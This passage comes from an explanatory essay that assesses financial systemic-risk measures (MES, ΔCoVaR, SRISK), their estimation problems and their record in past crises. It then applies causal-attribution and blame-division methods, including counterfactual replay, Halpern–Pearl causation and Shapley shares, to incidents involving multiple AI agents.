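The threshold rises with the cost of a crisis, because missing a risky bank then does more damage. It falls as capital becomes more expensive. Raising the share of risky banks from 1% to 25% moves the main threshold only from 73% to 78%.

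With the main figures, targeting by MES would cost about 1.65% of output a year and targeting by ΔCoVaR about 2.47%. Both are better than doing nothing, which costs 2.64%, but much worse than the blanket rule, which costs 0.72%.

I think this result depends heavily on the 90% standard of proof. If 20 of 200 banks are risky, each risky bank that escapes the capital requirement costs 2.64% ÷ 20 = 0.132% of output. Requiring extra capital from a bank costs 0.72% ÷ 200 = 0.0036%, about 1/37 as much. A supervisor who wanted only to minimize total cost would therefore require extra capital from any bank with more than about a 3% chance of being risky. That would spare the banks that almost never reach the top 20, and it would cost less than the blanket rule if the estimated chances were accurate.

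Danielsson and colleagues have a legal reason for the stricter standard. A survey found that most American federal judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 90% or higher, and firms contest these designations in court, as the insurer MetLife was doing at the time. Their test therefore shows how few banks a supervisor could single out if the decision were challenged in court. It is less informative about whether the scores are good enough for deciding which banks' books to read first, since a mistake there would waste only an afternoon.

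The same formula applies to agents. Suppose extra checks on every agent would cost an operator $20,000 a month, and the dangerous 10% of agents would together cause $100,000 of harm if unchecked. Targeting the checks is then worthwhile only if the operator can identify at least 82% (80 ÷ 98) of the dangerous agents. If checking every agent costs $2,000, the threshold rises to 98%, so cheap precautions should usually apply to every agent.

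### How much the modelling choices matter

Before computing a score, an analyst must make several choices that the data do not settle. *How reliable are systemic risk measures* (Pasieczna-Dixit, 2025) varied four of them for 47 European banks. It used six months, a year or two years of history, and weighted recent days either more than older ones or the same. It assumed that returns follow either a bell curve or a distribution with more extreme days, and that banks are linked either directly to one another or only through the market. These choices give 24 versions of each measure for each bank on each day.

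| Gap between the highest and lowest of 24 estimates, as a share of their average | MES | ΔCoVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level | 68% | 85% |
| 1% level | 114% | 185% |

If a bank's average ΔCoVaR is 0.10% and the estimates are spread evenly around it, a gap of 85% means they run from about 0.06% to 0.14%. The estimates differed for every bank on every day, and the gap typically widened just after turbulent periods such as 2008–2009 and 2020. In most cases the length of the history made the largest difference. A crash soon drops out of a short history but stays in a long one for years.

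A wide gap can leave the ranking of the banks unchanged, as it would if switching from two years of data to six months doubled every bank's estimate. Pasieczna-Dixit finds that rankings do become less dependable, but the percentages in the table describe the size of the scores. They are more worrying for someone who sets a charge in proportion to the score than for someone who only needs a ranking.

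Choosing how much history to use would be at least as awkward with agents as it is in finance, because their base models change so often that a long record soon goes out of date.

### A score that falls when risk rises

More data would reduce estimation error, but Löffler and Raupach (2015), in *Pitfalls in the use of systemic risk measures*, found problems that remain even with unlimited data. In their basic model, each member's return is

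return = loading × common factor + the member's own shock

where the loading is the member's sensitivity to the common factor. The shocks are independent of one another and of the factor, and all of them follow bell curves.

Take 20 members of equal size, all with a loading of 1, and let the common factor and each member's own shocks have a volatility of 2%. If returns average zero, the measures at the 5% level are

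ΔCoVaR = 1.645 × covariance ÷ member's volatility

MES = 2.063 × covariance ÷ system's volatility

The covariance measures how much the member and the system move together. It equals the variance of the common factor plus one-twentieth of the variance of the member's own shocks, because the member makes up one-twentieth of the system. In squared percentage points, that is 4 + 4 ÷ 20 = 4.2. Now suppose the volatility of one member's own shocks doubles.

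| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of the member's own shocks | 2% | 4% |
| Covariance with the system | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Member's total volatility | 2.83% | 4.47% |
| System's volatility | 2.05% | 2.06% |
| ΔCoVaR | 2.44% | 1.77% |
| MES | 4.23% | 4.81% |

The member has become riskier, and the system has become very slightly riskier too. The member's MES rises, but its ΔCoVaR falls by more than a quarter. The other 19 members still have a ΔCoVaR of 2.44%, so by that measure the member that took on more risk now appears the safest.

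ΔCoVaR falls because the covariance rises by only 14% while the member's volatility rises by 58%. More of the member's bad days now have causes specific to it, so they are weaker evidence about the state of the system. This is correct as a forecast, but if a regulator charges members according to their ΔCoVaR, a member can lower its charge by behaving more erratically.

Löffler and Raupach also derive when this happens. If all loadings are 1, a member that makes up 10% of the system can lower its ΔCoVaR by adding risk of its own until that risk is 2.8 times as volatile as the common factor. The limit is 1 for a member that makes up a third of the system and about 4.2 for one of our 20 members. Small members can therefore add the most risk of their own while still lowering their ΔCoVaR, and most agents in a large fleet are small. Similarly, the service failed on only 10% of the erratic agent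 F's 100 bad days, but the figure would have been 100% if F had failed only on the 10 days when the service did.

MES gives the right answer here, but not in every case. If a bank that makes up 45% of the system becomes more sensitive to the common factor, its MES rises, but in some simulations its competitors' MES rises proportionally more. ΔCoVaR has the same flaw. And when extreme returns are more common than under a normal distribution, a bank with a high loading on the common factor can sometimes lower its MES by taking on more bank-specific risk.

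### When one bank infects the others

The members in that example do not affect one another. Löffler and Raupach next simulated 50 equal banks, one of which is infectious. Whenever that bank's own shock is among its worst 5%, part of the loss spreads to every other bank. The scores below assume that 75% of the loss spreads, with ΔCoVaR at the 1% level and MES at the 5% level.

| | Infectious bank | Each infected bank |
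|---|---|---|
| ΔCoVaR | 2.08% | 2.80% |
| MES | 3.10% | 2.94% |

ΔCoVaR ranks the infectious bank below the banks it infects, even though it is supposed to measure how much each bank contributes to systemic risk. The infectious bank scores 2.08%, the same as the formula gives with no infection. In the simulations, its score barely changed until the share that spreads reached about 75%, while the infected banks' scores kept rising.

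This happens because ΔCoVaR depends on the worst outcomes for the system, given the state of one bank. When the infectious bank has a very bad day, the system's loss is larger on average than when an infected bank does, but it varies less, because either a bad common factor has hit every bank or the infectious bank's own shock has spread to them all. When an infected bank is in distress, the system's loss varies more, and its worst outcomes involve larger losses.

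Löffler and Raupach repeated the simulation with ten variations of the set-up, such as a larger infectious bank, five infectious banks or rarer infections. ΔCoVaR ranked the infectious bank below the infected ones in all ten. MES ranked it above them in nine, usually by a small margin. In the exception, half of the damage reached the other banks a day after the shock that caused it.

That exception matters for agents because an agent may read a corrupted file hours or days after another agent wrote it. A supervisor who compares losses hour by hour could miss the connection, but comparing them week by week would leave far fewer observations.

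A charge based on ΔCoVaR would also reward a bank for becoming infectious, because doing so could raise its competitors' charges and leave its own unchanged.

### Systemic risk and systematic risk

In the example with 20 members, nothing spreads from one member to another, yet each has a ΔCoVaR of 2.44%. All but about 0.12 percentage points of that comes from the common factor. In finance, exposure to a common factor is called systematic risk. It is easy to confuse with systemic risk, and a high score on these measures can reflect either.

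Levent Güntay and Paul Kupiec suggested in 2014 that economists should distinguish between risk that spreads from bank to bank and risk from a shock that hits them all. Löffler and Raupach count both as systemic, because a common shock, such as the bursting of a bubble, can bring down a financial system without spreading between banks. This seems right for estimating how much danger the system is in. But the distinction is essential for attribution, because restraining one agent may stop a cascade that starts with it but does almost nothing about a fault in a shared base model.

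The supervisor could try to separate the two kinds of risk by calculating the score that the common factor alone would produce and treating only the excess as a sign of spillovers. With the 50 banks, this gives an excess of about 0.7 points for each infected bank and none for the bank that infected them. The supervisor would learn that something was spreading but would look for the source in the wrong place. Extreme days in the common factor could also produce an excess when nothing was spreading.

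### Whether the measures answer different questions

A defender of the measures could reply that the lists need not match, because ΔCoVaR measures how much a firm contributes to the system's risk, MES measures how exposed the firm is to it, and SRISK also depends on the firm's debts. Pasieczna-Dixit expects MES and ΔCoVaR to agree only if one firm dominates the market or all firms depend very heavily on the same factor. Neither condition held in her data, where the largest bank made up 11% of the index and the average correlation between banks was 39%. *What drives systemic bank risk in Europe* reports a difference of the kind this reply predicts, with large banks in one country contributing most to the system's risk by ΔCoVaR and banks in another country most exposed by MES.

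The reply is correct, but it does not explain the pattern of overlaps very well. MES and SRISK both measure exposure but share only 18.9% of their top tens, while MES and ΔCoVaR share 43% even though they measure risk in opposite directions. Firm size seems to matter more than direction. SRISK is an amount of money, so large firms dominate its list, whereas Benoit and colleagues used MES and ΔCoVaR in percentage terms. Multiplying MES and ΔCoVaR by each firm's market value would probably bring the lists closer together, which would show that some of the disagreement comes from the difference in units.

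The reply also does not help with estimation error. Danielsson and colleagues compared each measure only with itself, on slightly different histories, and it still failed to pick out most of the same banks consistently. The infectious bank is a harder case for defenders, because people most often use ΔCoVaR to find which bank adds most to the system's risk. Adrian and Brunnermeier's warning that the measure is not causal is a fair answer, but it does not identify that bank.

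When estimation error is too large to separate two firms' scores, a supervisor who ranks one above the other suggests a difference that the data do not support. Armanious (2024), in *Too-systemic-to-fail*, adds a statistical test to ΔCoVaR, MES and SRISK for this reason, and applies it to the eurozone's financial sectors and member states instead of individual firms. A supervisor could similarly test groups of agents that share an operator or a base model. Each group would have more bad days to estimate from, but the results would not show which agent within the group was responsible.

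## How the measures performed in financial crises

Noisy scores could still be useful for ranking firms if those with the highest scores tended to be the ones in trouble when a crisis came. A measure might also warn of a crisis by rising across the whole system beforehand, or show which firms caused the damage. It can do one of these without the others. For example, if every firm's score doubled in the year before each crisis, the measure would warn of every crisis but wouldn't help in choosing which firm to examine. The evidence on ranking is fairly good, but the evidence on warning is weak. There is almost no evidence on causation, because economists have nothing to check the scores against.

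### Ranking American firms since 1895

The strongest case for the measures comes from *Systemic Risk Measures*, which Acharya and colleagues extended back to 1895 for the version published in 2025. Two of its three authors helped create the measures. Acharya and colleagues identify 21 periods of stress between 1902 and 2023, each dated from the low point to the high point of a credit spread, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay on their bonds. They calculate each firm's scores from data available before the period began, then check how volatile its shares were during the period and how much they lost.

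Firms with higher scores generally had more volatile shares and larger losses than other firms in the same episode. Comparisons across episodes were less reliable. Among non-bank firms, Acharya and colleagues found that a higher ΔCoVaR went with lower volatility when they pooled all the episodes, and with higher volatility only when they compared each firm with others in the same episode. This is consistent with the fact that scores based on current prices tend to be low before a crisis.

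Even within an episode, the scores leave most of the outcome unexplained. The best combination of a market measure and leverage explained 4.3% of the differences in volatility between banks, and the best one for returns explained 1.0%. These were the best results from 480 regressions that compared market measures with balance-sheet data, so they probably overstate slightly how much the measures explain.

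ΔCoVaR also predicted volatility much better in the worst crises. In the Great Depression and the crisis of 2007–2008, one extra percentage point of ΔCoVaR was associated with 2.95 points more volatility. In the milder episodes the figure was 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero. MES and exposure ΔCoVaR still predicted volatility in those episodes, which include the three most recent in this table.

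| Episode in American markets | Rise in credit spread (points) | S&P 500 share index | Financial shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2007 – November 2008 | 6.44 | −41% | −52% |
| March – September 2011 | 1.16 | −15% | −19% |
| December 2019 – March 2020 | 2.37 | −20% | −18% |
| January – May 2023 | 0.15 | +3% | −3% |

### Predicting which banks fail

Between 1959 and 2023, 51 of 1,131 listed American banks failed or needed help from the deposit insurer. To test how well a score identifies these banks, Acharya and colleagues calculate the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen bank that fails within a year had a higher score than a randomly chosen bank that does not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scores would give 1. The results in their 2024 version were as follows.

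| Predictor | AUC, one year ahead |
|---|---|
| SRISK ÷ market value of equity | 0.911 |
| Market leverage | 0.887 |
| Book equity ÷ assets | 0.815 |
| MES | 0.647 |
| ΔCoVaR | 0.571 |

The 2025 version has almost the same figures for SRISK (0.910) and market leverage (0.880). Most of SRISK's success therefore comes from leverage, which anyone can calculate from a balance sheet and a share price. The part that measures how a bank's share price moves with the market adds about 0.03.

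Because bank failures are rare, most alarms can be false even with an AUC of 0.91. If the scores of failing and surviving banks follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 83% of the banks about to fail also flags about 17% of the others. The 2024 data contain 33,250 quarterly observations, of which at most 204 fall in the year before one of the 51 failures. The threshold would flag about 170 of those and about 5,600 others, so only 3% of its alarms would be right. That is still nearly five times the rate for a bank picked at random.

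Supervisors already have accounts, so it matters more what the measures add to them. Acharya and colleagues compare them with a model by Correia, Luck and Verner that uses a bank's profits, its reliance on fixed-term deposits and its recent growth. In the 2024 version this model had an AUC of 0.841. Adding ΔCoVaR raised it to 0.859, adding MES raised it to 0.885, and adding MES and market leverage together raised it to 0.898. But adding the plain book equity ratio raised it to 0.892, so a supervisor could get nearly all of the improvement without looking at share prices. (Acharya and colleagues caution against comparing these figures with the 0.911 for SRISK alone, because the samples differ slightly.)

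In the 2025 version, the best combination of ΔCoVaR, leverage and accounts improved on the accounts alone by 10% one year ahead and 9% three years ahead. Without the accounts, the market measures did worse than the balance-sheet model over three and five years. In banks that later failed, MES began to rise about eight quarters before the last regulatory report and ΔCoVaR about six, but neither rose by much. SRISK was clearly higher only in the last three quarters, when it was up by almost two standard deviations.

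### Panics before deposit insurance

Until 1933, most American depositors stood to lose their money if their bank failed, so their withdrawals in a panic showed which banks they trusted least. In *Back to the Future*, Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues (2018) used these withdrawals to test ΔCoVaR and SRISK on eight panics between 1873 and 1931. Their data cover 92 members of the New York Clearing House, an association of banks that published its members' balance sheets every week. They compared each bank's scores one, three and six months before a panic with its share of the total deposits the banks lost.

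Both measures predicted which banks would lose the most deposits. SRISK still did so after Brownlees and colleagues controlled for size, leverage, beta, volatility and VaR, but ΔCoVaR did so only when they left VaR out of the controls. Some of this success reflects size, since a large bank usually accounts for a large share of lost deposits and the versions of the measures used here grow with a bank's size. Size alone ranked the banks about as well as either measure, although the regressions suggest that the measures had some predictive power beyond size.

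Leverage predicts modern failures well but rarely predicted these runs. Brownlees and colleagues attribute this kind of change to regulation, because each new set of rules makes some kinds of funding more profitable and banks move their risks accordingly. A predictor can therefore stop working when the system changes.

The panic of 1907 shows that risk measures can mislead when the data omit important institutions. The National Bank of Commerce ranked first by SRISK and third by ΔCoVaR, and it later lost more deposits than any other bank in the data. But the panic began among trust companies, which took deposits much as banks did but are missing from the data. People who withdrew money from the trusts deposited much of it in clearing house banks, so a regulator who watched only those banks would have thought the system fairly stable. A supervisor who monitors only registered AI agents could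 likewise overlook trouble among unregistered ones.

SRISK is also a forecast in dollars, so one can check its size as well as its ranking. In most of the panics, each extra dollar of predicted shortfall went with about two dollars of actual shortfall. The ratio was close to one only in 1931. The forecasts assumed a 10% market fall, and there is no reason to expect them to be right when the market falls by a different amount.

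### Warning that a crisis is coming

Brownlees and colleagues also tested whether the sum of all the banks' scores predicted falls in total deposits one to three months ahead. It did so only slightly, and in 1907 ΔCoVaR moved in the wrong direction. They conclude that "it appears we have made little progress" in predicting the next crisis.

In *Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy*, Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2015) instead tested whether 19 measures, including ΔCoVaR and MES averaged over the 20 largest financial firms, could predict bad surprises in American industrial production from 1946 to 2011, with shorter periods for Britain and the euro area. A surprise is growth that differs from what production's own recent record would predict. They focused on the worst fifth of surprises because financial distress can cause a slump, but its absence doesn't cause a boom.

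Many of the measures seemed to work when the whole history was available, but few did when each forecast could use only earlier data. The volatility of large financial firms' shares and a related measure based on value at risk were the only ones that helped in every region and period. The volatility of other companies' shares had little or no predictive power, so the result did not just reflect general market volatility.

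Giglio and colleagues did better with a combined index, which weighted each measure by how well it had predicted bad surprises in the past. The index improved forecasts fairly consistently. This makes the disagreement between the measures somewhat less troubling, since each may contain a little information that the others lack. But the index doesn't help with attribution, because it describes the whole system and doesn't divide the risk among firms.

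Aggregate SRISK has a better record in Brownlees and Engle's own tests, where increases in SRISK predicted lower industrial production and higher unemployment up to a year later. However, their main analysis covers 2005 to 2012, which includes only one major American crisis, and a measure could easily have risen before that crisis by chance.

Warnings are also hard to judge because people act on them. Giglio and colleagues found that when systemic risk measures rise, the Federal Reserve becomes more likely to cut interest rates sharply. If the cut prevents a slump, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. The same will happen with agents whenever an operator responds to a high score by slowing them down.

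### 2007 to 2009

In *Measuring Systemic Risk*, Acharya and colleagues rank financial firms by their MES in June 2007, just before the crisis. Bear Stearns was third. The others in the top five were two exchange operators, an online broker and the property firm CB Richard Ellis, none of which did much to cause the crisis. A second ranking, which combines MES with leverage and type of firm, looks much more like a list of the firms that got into trouble.

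| Firm | MES rank, June 2007 | Combined rank, June 2007 | SRISK rank, 29 August 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | 3 | 1 | Already sold |
| Freddie Mac (mortgage finance) | 61 | 2 | 6 |
| Lehman Brothers | Top 10 | Top 5 | 11 |
| Countrywide (mortgage lender) | 24 | 6 | Already sold |
| CB Richard Ellis | 5 | 24 | Not in the top 11 |

The combined ranking benefits from hindsight. Acharya and colleagues chose its weights to fit the losses that firms suffered between July 2007 and December 2008, so nobody could have calculated it in June 2007. Leverage explained about four times as much of those losses as MES did. MES also predicted the losses less well when calculated from data that ended a few months earlier, which is a problem for supervisors because they need time to act.

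SRISK does not need weights fitted to the crisis. Brownlees and Engle calculate that Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman were among the largest contributors to systemic risk in early 2005. They also find that a firm's SRISK before the crisis helped predict how much capital the authorities later gave it, even after allowing for its size.

In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Lehman Was Not Alone*, Robert Engle looks back at the ranking for 29 August 2008, just over two weeks before Lehman's bankruptcy. Citigroup was first, with an expected shortfall of $139 billion. The insurer AIG was seventh, and Lehman was eleventh with $48 billion. The ten firms above Lehman, excluding JPMorgan Chase, needed about $700 billion, the amount the government requested for its rescue fund. The calculation assumes a 40% market fall, similar to the one that had happened by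 the time Engle wrote, which makes the match less impressive.

AIG is a harder case for MES. The firm's MES was relatively low in 2007, although its leverage was above average. Its worst losses came from contracts that insured mortgage securities against default, and share prices could hardly reflect that danger while investors did not understand it. In a separate ranking by Dungey, Luciani and Veredes (2012), the systemic risk of insurers kept climbing until the government rescued AIG, while the risk of deposit-taking banks had been falling since late 2007. Lehman and Citigroup were consistently in the ranking's top ten until late 2008.

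In the official stress tests of early 2009, examiners spent two months estimating how much capital the 19 largest American banks would lack if the economy got worse, and told ten of them to raise $74.6 billion in total. Acharya and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.6 between these shortfalls, relative to capital, and MES measured up to March 2009. The relationship was considerably weaker for MES measured before Lehman failed. Citigroup was not among the worst banks in the official results, but the examiners had taken into account a government guarantee on $301 billion of its assets.

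### The euro area in 2011 and 2012

Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the official European stress test in July 2011. That October, governments had to rescue it and break it up. The test compared banks' capital with their risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe-looking assets count for little or nothing. Dexia held large amounts of government bonds, many of which had a weight of zero.

Consider a bank with equity of 10 and assets of 500, of which 400 are government bonds with a risk weight of zero. Its official capital ratio would look healthy at 10% of risk-weighted assets, but its capital is only 2% of total assets. SRISK would show a serious problem because it uses total liabilities. If the bank's shares are worth the same as its book equity and would lose half their value in a crisis, SRISK is 0.08 × 490 − 0.92 × 5 = 34.6, more than three times the bank's equity.

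This difference appears in real rankings. According to Brownlees and Engle, American stress tests rank banks much as SRISK does if the official shortfalls are expressed as a share of total assets, but quite differently if they are expressed as a share of risk-weighted assets. The gaps are larger in the European tests. This evidence favours SRISK, but it does not show that SRISK would have ranked Dexia above other European banks with similar leverage.

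SRISK also leaves out how soon a bank's debts fall due. Dexia depended heavily on short-term loans, and its lenders stopped renewing them. A bank with the same SRISK but funded by thirty-year bonds could have survived.

### March 2020

A ranking of banks might have shown which ones would suffer most in March 2020, though not where the shock would start, because it came from a pandemic. MES was better suited than ΔCoVaR to identifying those banks, given the two measures' records in episodes short of a full banking crisis.

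The average MES of American financial firms had been rising since the euro crisis. This was a poor warning, because a supervisor cannot tell when to act from a measure that rises for most of a decade.

Central banks then bought bonds and made loans on an enormous scale, and no large American bank failed. The market's fall was shorter than the one SRISK usually assumes, so its forecasts went largely untested. The outcome does not show whether banks with a high SRISK were safer than they looked or whether the central banks saved them.

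### 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors, most of whose money was uninsured, rushed to withdraw it. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic in May. As the table of episodes shows, the American stock market rose slightly over this period. MES and SRISK both assume a falling market, so they are poorly suited to a run that happens without one.

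The three banks are among the 51 failures in the data of Acharya and colleagues, but good average performance across all 51 is weak evidence of how well the measures did on these three. Their result on run risk, which they measure by changes in the uninsured share of a bank's deposits, is more relevant. It was the only outcome on which the balance-sheet model did better than every market measure. Iyengar, Luo and colleagues (2017) had already objected that SRISK relies on share prices without much checking against firms' financial statements. Silicon Valley Bank had disclosed both its bond losses and its uninsured deposits in its accounts.

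Credit Suisse, which UBS took over that March in a deal arranged by the Swiss authorities, differed in that much of its trouble was specific to the bank. Years of losses and scandals had driven customers away. Because ΔCoVaR can fall when a firm adds risk of its own, a bank in slow decline may look less dangerous by that measure as it gets worse. SRISK should be more useful because it rises with leverage, which increases as the share price falls, but supervisors could already see the bank's share price falling.

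### Suffering in a crisis and causing one

Nearly all of these tests compare a firm's score with what later happened to the same firm. Share losses, withdrawals, capital shortfalls, rescues and failures are signs of exposure, so they are reasonable outcomes to test MES and SRISK against. A proper test of ΔCoVaR would compare the scores with the damage each firm did to others, but nobody has a list of that damage.

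To measure how much each firm contributed to the 2008 crisis, an economist would have to know how much the financial system would have lost if Lehman alone had been sound, or AIG alone, and so on for every firm. Rescues make this harder. Citigroup had a much higher SRISK than Lehman but did less visible damage. This does not show that SRISK ranked them wrongly, because the government rescued Citigroup and let Lehman fail. If governments tend to save the firms whose failure would do the most harm, the largest contributions never appear in the record of losses.

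Data on lending come closest to a test of contribution. Acharya and colleagues find that during periods of stress, one extra percentage point of ΔCoVaR was associated with quarterly loan growth 1.14 points lower. A bank that stops lending hurts its customers, as the theory behind MES and SRISK assumes. But lending can also fall because customers want to borrow less, or because losses that began at other banks have weakened the lender. Acharya and colleagues call it "a tall order" to separate contagion from risks that firms have in common.

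A similar test would mislead the operator of agents D, E and F. If the service's next ten failures follow the pattern of the first ten, a ranking by exposure will predict almost perfectly which agents are harmed. An operator who took that as proof that the ranking identifies the agents responsible would restrict D and F but not E, which could then bring the service down again.

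## Finding out who drove a particular incident

Operators of AI agents can often investigate an incident by counterfactual replay. They copy the agents, restore the files the agents were working on, and run the incident again with one action replaced and everything else nearly unchanged. Nobody can rerun the 2008 crisis this way to see what would have happened if Lehman Brothers had been sound. Replay has a narrower purpose than the financial measures, which describe how a firm tends to behave over many days. It is meant to show what made the difference in a single incident.

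The order of the work matters, because each step limits what the later ones can achieve:

1. Secure the logs, before agents overwrite shared files and developers retire the model versions involved.
2. Define the harm, including its size and when it began.
3. Choose a baseline for each agent, meaning what it would have done instead.
4. Replay the incident with various agents or actions set to their baselines.
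5. Attribute the harm, either with a test of causation or by dividing the loss into shares.
6. Report the uncertainty, including how much the result changes under other reasonable choices in steps 2 to 5.

### What to record at each handoff

A handoff is any point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input, through a message or a shared file. Recording only the outputs is often not enough to show which agent caused a failure. If a summary omits a customer's deadline, the summary alone does not show whether the agent that wrote it dropped the deadline or never received it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents that records only the agents' outputs. They judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures.

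Researchers collected 220 failures with complete records, hid parts of the records from an automated investigator built on a language model, and measured how often it still found the agent and step at fault.

| Available to the investigator | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the system | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
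| All of these | 66% | 30% |
| All of these, plus replay | 67% | 33% |

For each step, Chen and colleagues record which agent acted, everything it received, everything it produced, and the raw log of any tool it used, including whether the tool succeeded. For the run as a whole, they keep the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's code. That is a good minimum for debugging. Emergent harm calls for several more items:

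- the version of each file or message that the agent actually read, since a shared file may have changed since another agent wrote it
- the time of each action on a common clock, so that an investigator can tell who reacted to whom
- the state of any shared resource at that moment, such as the number of requests already in the queue
- the version and settings of the base model
- the operator, and the person or firm for whom the agent was acting.

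When agents in the AI Village searched for a contact list that did not exist, a log of outputs would show that Claude Sonnet created the empty file. To trace the error back to o3, an investigator would need to know what Claude Sonnet had read beforehand.

### When removing one agent changes nothing

The simplest use of a replay is the but-for test, under which an action caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred without that action. The result depends on how the investigator defines the harm. For example, agents A, B and C sent 50, 30 and 30 requests to a service that can handle 70, and caused a loss of $40,000. If the harm is the full $40,000, all three pass the test, because removing any one of them would have reduced the loss. If the harm is that the service overloaded at all, only A passes, because removing only B or only C would still have left 80 requests.

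The but-for test fails when there are more causes than the harm needed. Suppose eleven agents decide by majority vote whether to delete a database, and all eleven vote to delete it. Changing any single vote still leaves a majority of ten to one, so no agent's vote passes the test, even though the votes are the only reason the database was deleted. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem in *Responsibility and Blame*, using an election won 11–0.

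The test also fails when one cause produces the harm before another can. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so by the but-for test, her throw was not a cause.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation handles both cases by letting the investigator change other circumstances before applying the test. Leaving out some technical detail, an action is a cause of the harm if

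- the action and the harm both occurred
- under some change to the other circumstances, the harm depends on the action
- under that same change, the harm still occurs as long as the action does, even if we set events along the way back to what really happened.

In the vote, we can take any vote to delete and switch five of the others. The result is then 6–5 and the vote we took is decisive, so all eleven votes are causes. In the bottle example, if we suppose that Billy does not throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy. If we suppose instead that Suzy does not throw, it depends on Billy, but this fails the last condition. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives even though he throws. Only Suzy's throw is a cause.

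That verdict requires a description of events that includes whose rock hit the bottle. If the description covers only who threw, both throws count as causes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that two people with different models of the same events may disagree about the cause. He considers this an advantage because they can then argue about which model describes the world better. With AI agents, resolving the disagreement may depend on the logs. Two agents that each order the deletion of the same file look equally responsible unless the log shows which command took effect.

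### Degree of responsibility

Calling all eleven votes causes doesn't distinguish a unanimous vote from a close one. Chockler and Halpern therefore define

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + the smallest number of other changes needed before the harm depends on the action)

| Votes to delete – votes against | Passes the but-for test | Degree of responsibility of each vote to delete | Sum of the degrees | Shapley share of each |
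|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | No | 1/6 | 1.83 | 1/11 |
| 8–3 | No | 1/3 | 2.67 | 1/8 |
| 6–5 | Yes | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |

The degrees describe how close each agent came to being decisive. They do not add up to 1, so they cannot serve directly as shares of a loss. If the harm is any overload of the service, A's degree is 1, while B and C each have a degree of 1/2 because either becomes decisive once the other is absent.

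Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which is the responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given what it knew or ought to have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have zero, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, Agent B may have been unable to see how many requests A and C were sending, in which case its degree of blame could be well below 1/2.

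### Agents that respond to one another

In the election, everyone votes independently, but agents often act on what other agents have just done. This is a problem for the Halpern–Pearl definition. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin adds poison only because he sees the antidote there, and the man survives. The definition counts the antidote as a cause of his survival because the poison would have killed him without it, even though there would have been no poison without the antidote. The same problem arises when a security tester sends a malicious file only after checking that a filter is on.

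Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that takes into account the information each agent acted on. In a simulated card game, doing so changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method. Their methods also close a loophole in the original formula, which let an agent lower a harmful command's degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/3 by sending the command three times, because two of the copies would then have to change before changing the third made a difference.

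### Which properties of blame conflict

The same researchers had already studied how to divide blame when a team with a common goal makes a long series of decisions. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) defines the loss as the best result the team could have achieved minus the result it did achieve. Instead of removing agents, the researchers calculate how much of this shortfall each group could have avoided by acting as well as possible while everyone else behaved as before. They want a rule for blame to meet several conditions, including three that the Shapley value meets: the blame adds up to the shortfall, agents who could have made the same difference to every group get the same blame, and an agent who could have made no difference gets none. They also want an agent never to get more blame for behaving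 in a way that improves the team's result, given what the others do.

They prove that no rule meets all four conditions. The Shapley value fails the one on incentives. To see why, take a writing agent whose work a reviewing agent can either check or pass straight on. A day's work is worth the following amounts:

| | Reviewer checks everything | Reviewer passes work on |
|---|---|---|
| Careful writer | $5,000 | $10,000 |
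| Careless writer | $4,000 | $0 |

The writer is in fact careless, so the reviewer ought to check the work. Checking leaves the team $6,000 short of the best possible result, while passing the work on leaves it $10,000 short.

| Rule | Reviewer's blame if it checks | Reviewer's blame if it passes work on | Total blame assigned if it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each agent alone could have avoided | $0 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
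| Shapley value | $2,500 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Average participation | $1,000 | $3,000 | $2,333 |

Under the Shapley value, the reviewer gets more blame if it checks. Checking a careful writer's work wastes $5,000, so the reviewer is assigned $5,000 in the order where the writer becomes careful first and nothing in the other order, an average of $2,500. Blaming each agent only for what it alone could have avoided gives the reviewer the right incentive but leaves $5,000 of the shortfall unassigned. In simulations by Triantafyllou and colleagues, that rule assigned no blame when an improvement required two agents to change together.

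Average participation is a compromise. For every group, it takes the shortfall that the group could have avoided and divides it equally among the members who can make a difference, then averages the results over all groups. It never assigns more than the total shortfall, and it satisfies a weaker version of the condition on incentives. An operator who uses blame to decide which agents to retrain should probably accept that some of the shortfall may go unassigned, since dividing all of it would teach the reviewer to stop checking.

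### Replaying simulated crises

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) combined replay with the Shapley value for agents built on language models. The paper used simulations of an economy in which 10 agents choose whether to work and how much to spend, a stock market with 10 traders, and a social network with 20 users. The harmful events were unstable inflation, unstable share prices and polarised opinions, and experts set the level at which each counted as extreme.

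Tang and colleagues treat every action by every agent as a separate participant. An average run has between about 270 and 410 actions, depending on the simulation. The procedure is as follows:

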